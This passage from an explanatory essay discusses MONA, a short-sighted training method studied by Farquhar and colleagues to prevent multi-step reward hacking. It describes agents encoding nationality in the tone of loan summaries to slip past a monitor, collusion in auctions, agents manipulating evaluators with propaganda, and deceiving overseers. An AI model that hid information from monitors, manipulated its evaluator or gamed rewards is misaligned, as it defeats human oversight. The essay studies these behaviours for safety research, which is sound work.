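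These three tasks support the claim that ordinary training can find hidden multi-step plans, but it doesn't always do so. In a fourth task, which Farquhar's team left out of the main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

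The experiments also provide little evidence about how much useful performance is lost under MONA. In each task, the lost reward was mostly reward the designers didn't want the agent to earn. A fair test would need a task in which the best plan is both good and hard for the evaluator to understand.

### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

A developer might try to improve the approval by checking what happens after each step. Farquhar's team did this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision after each summary, then using the result as the approval for that summary. This brought the unfair labels back into the approval. The agent was still short-sighted, but it soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries again, because a gloomy summary led the frozen model to reject the applicant.

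Farquhar and his co-authors rank six ways of forming approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of the approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The evaluator predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Very safe, but excludes plans the evaluator couldn't carry out |
| The evaluator predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Rewards a step only if the evaluator can see why it helps |
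| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | The forecaster may notice a hack and correctly predict that it will pay |
| The evaluator finishes the task, in a simulation or in reality | The agent can nudge the evaluator into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Close to ordinary training if the simulation is accurate |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The same as ordinary training |

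The main experiments used the second kind of approval. CollabLLM's reward belongs in the fifth row because the assistant being trained finishes each simulated conversation. This reward scores a single reply but gives the assistant much the same incentives as a reward summed over the whole conversation.

The ranking conflicts with the advice in *RLHS* to show evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate. Farquhar and colleagues respond that, for future systems more capable than people, it will be safer to keep approval based on foresight and address single-step problems such as flattery by other means. Which advice is better depends on how far one trusts the measure of the outcome. A delivered television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and ignoring that fact would only preserve the shopper's mistake. In the loan task, however, the labels were unfair, so learning more about them made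 the agent worse.

### Is approval easier to give than reward?

The most direct challenge to the third premise is that judging an action in advance is usually harder than recognising a good result. A program can easily tell who has won a game of Go, but to approve each move it would have to know how good the move was. When an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can give a reward of 0 and wait for the answer, because the learning algorithm will pass the later reward back to the email. MONA's evaluator must judge the email straight away, before the answer arrives.

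The main defence of approval is that it is less vulnerable to errors than a reward formula. The bicycle agent rode in circles because of one flaw in a formula, while a person approving single actions would have had to endorse the circling repeatedly. Knox and Stone's experiments partly support this defence, since the kind of feedback that led far-sighted learners to move in loops trained short-sighted ones well. But the trainers knew the right move in every square, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where the evaluator hopes the agent will find something new.

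Approval and reward can also carry exactly the same information. Let M(s,a) be the approval for an action. A designer can convert it into a reward for a patient learner:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

When the learner adds the best value available from the next state, the subtracted term cancels and M(s,a) remains, so both learners prefer the same actions. In the clarifying-question example with γ = 1, accurate approval is 7 for asking and 5 for answering at once, and the best approval on the next turn is 5 after asking and 1 after answering. The converted rewards are therefore 7 − 5 = 2 and 5 − 1 = 4, which are the original ratings.

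The conversion also preserves the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator wrongly gives the hasty answer an approval of 8, the reward for that answer becomes 8 − 1 = 7, and the patient learner's total is again 8. Short-sighted training therefore has no advantage if the feedback is fixed in advance and the patient learner receives an exact conversion of it. Its advantage must come from the feedback that people and programs actually give, and from cases where the agent can influence later feedback.

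### Does manipulation move to the evaluator?

Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda that would win over its evaluator. To judge the first paragraph by where it leads, the evaluator has to imagine the rest of the book. If it imagines the book in enough detail, the imagined propaganda could persuade the evaluator too, and the first paragraph would receive undeserved approval. A vague forecast would avoid this, but the evaluator might then fail to recognise a brilliant plot. Critics conclude that an evaluator with enough foresight to train a highly capable agent is also exposed to manipulation by that agent.

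This objection is strongest when the agent is at least about as capable as the evaluator. A defender can reply that the evaluator may recognise propaganda in the forecast and disapprove, and that vague forecasts may be good enough for many tasks. Neither side has an experiment that measures how much detail useful approval needs. The frozen-model result comes closest, but it shows manipulation returning when approval depends on a simulated outcome rather than a person's prediction.

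In *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes explains why the timing of the judgement could still help. An agent that maximises an evaluation it will receive later has a reason to deceive the evaluator first. If today's evaluator judges the plan, a plan to deceive them scores badly because they haven't yet been deceived. Byrnes compares this with someone who takes pride in being honest because a person they admire values honesty. The idea of tricking that person into praising them for honesty would immediately feel wrong, even if the trick were sure to work.

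But a real evaluator can't inspect every plan. Byrnes points out that one person considers millions of plans a year, and that useful AI work might need billions or trillions of evaluations. Developers would have to train a stand-in for the evaluator, and the agent could then benefit wherever the stand-in and the real person disagreed. Byrnes offers no solution to this problem.

### Short-sighted training and short-sighted reasoning

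MONA makes the training short-sighted, but an agent trained with γ = 0 can still reason about the distant consequences of its actions. If a chess master scores each move by how likely it is to lead to a win, the best way for the agent to earn high scores is to look many moves ahead. Similarly, language models trained to predict the next word can write coherent paragraphs.

Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic of short-sighted training, warns that an agent may learn to pursue goals of its own while it works. MONA would not reward a harmful long-term plan, but an agent that already had such a goal might carry out the plan anyway. Some defenders of short-sighted training accept this point and don't expect the method to remove the ability to plan. They value it because it removes one reason training might produce harmful plans.

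The removal is also imperfect. A step might earn approval for good reasons and happen to prepare a hack, which the agent could then complete in one more step. Farquhar's team think that an agent is much less likely to stumble on such a hack than to find it by deliberate search, but they don't prove a limit on how often this could happen. A shorter horizon usually gives up reward, but there are exceptions. In one constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the second step makes the worse path look better.

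### The limit of the evaluator's foresight

Under MONA, all useful information about the distant future comes from the evaluator, so the agent can't be trained to pursue benefits the evaluator fails to foresee. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An evaluator would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn under MONA.

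The agent can nevertheless act better than its evaluator. Suppose the approval for each action is the value of the state it leads to if an expert takes over from there. The agent then chooses the action with the highest approval at every step. Farquhar and his co-authors prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert's. In the clarifying-question example with γ = 1, an expert who asks half the time earns 6 on average, as would an agent that copied the expert perfectly. An agent trained on accurate approval always asks and earns 7.

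MONA finds the best policy if the approval is perfectly accurate for that policy, but such approval is as hard to obtain as the V* of reward shaping. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that did the task as intended, so the approval was almost perfectly accurate.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaces that advice with approval learned from examples. One simple model predicts the probability that an action belongs to intended behaviour, another predicts the probability that it belongs to a hack, and the agent's approval is the first minus the second. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Longer training could have taught it to do the task or to cheat. An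 agent that fails most of the time has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

In 2025 Farquhar and his co-authors advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them. Training an agent against a weak monitor can teach it to avoid detection, as happened in the loan task, which makes the monitor less useful for noticing problems.
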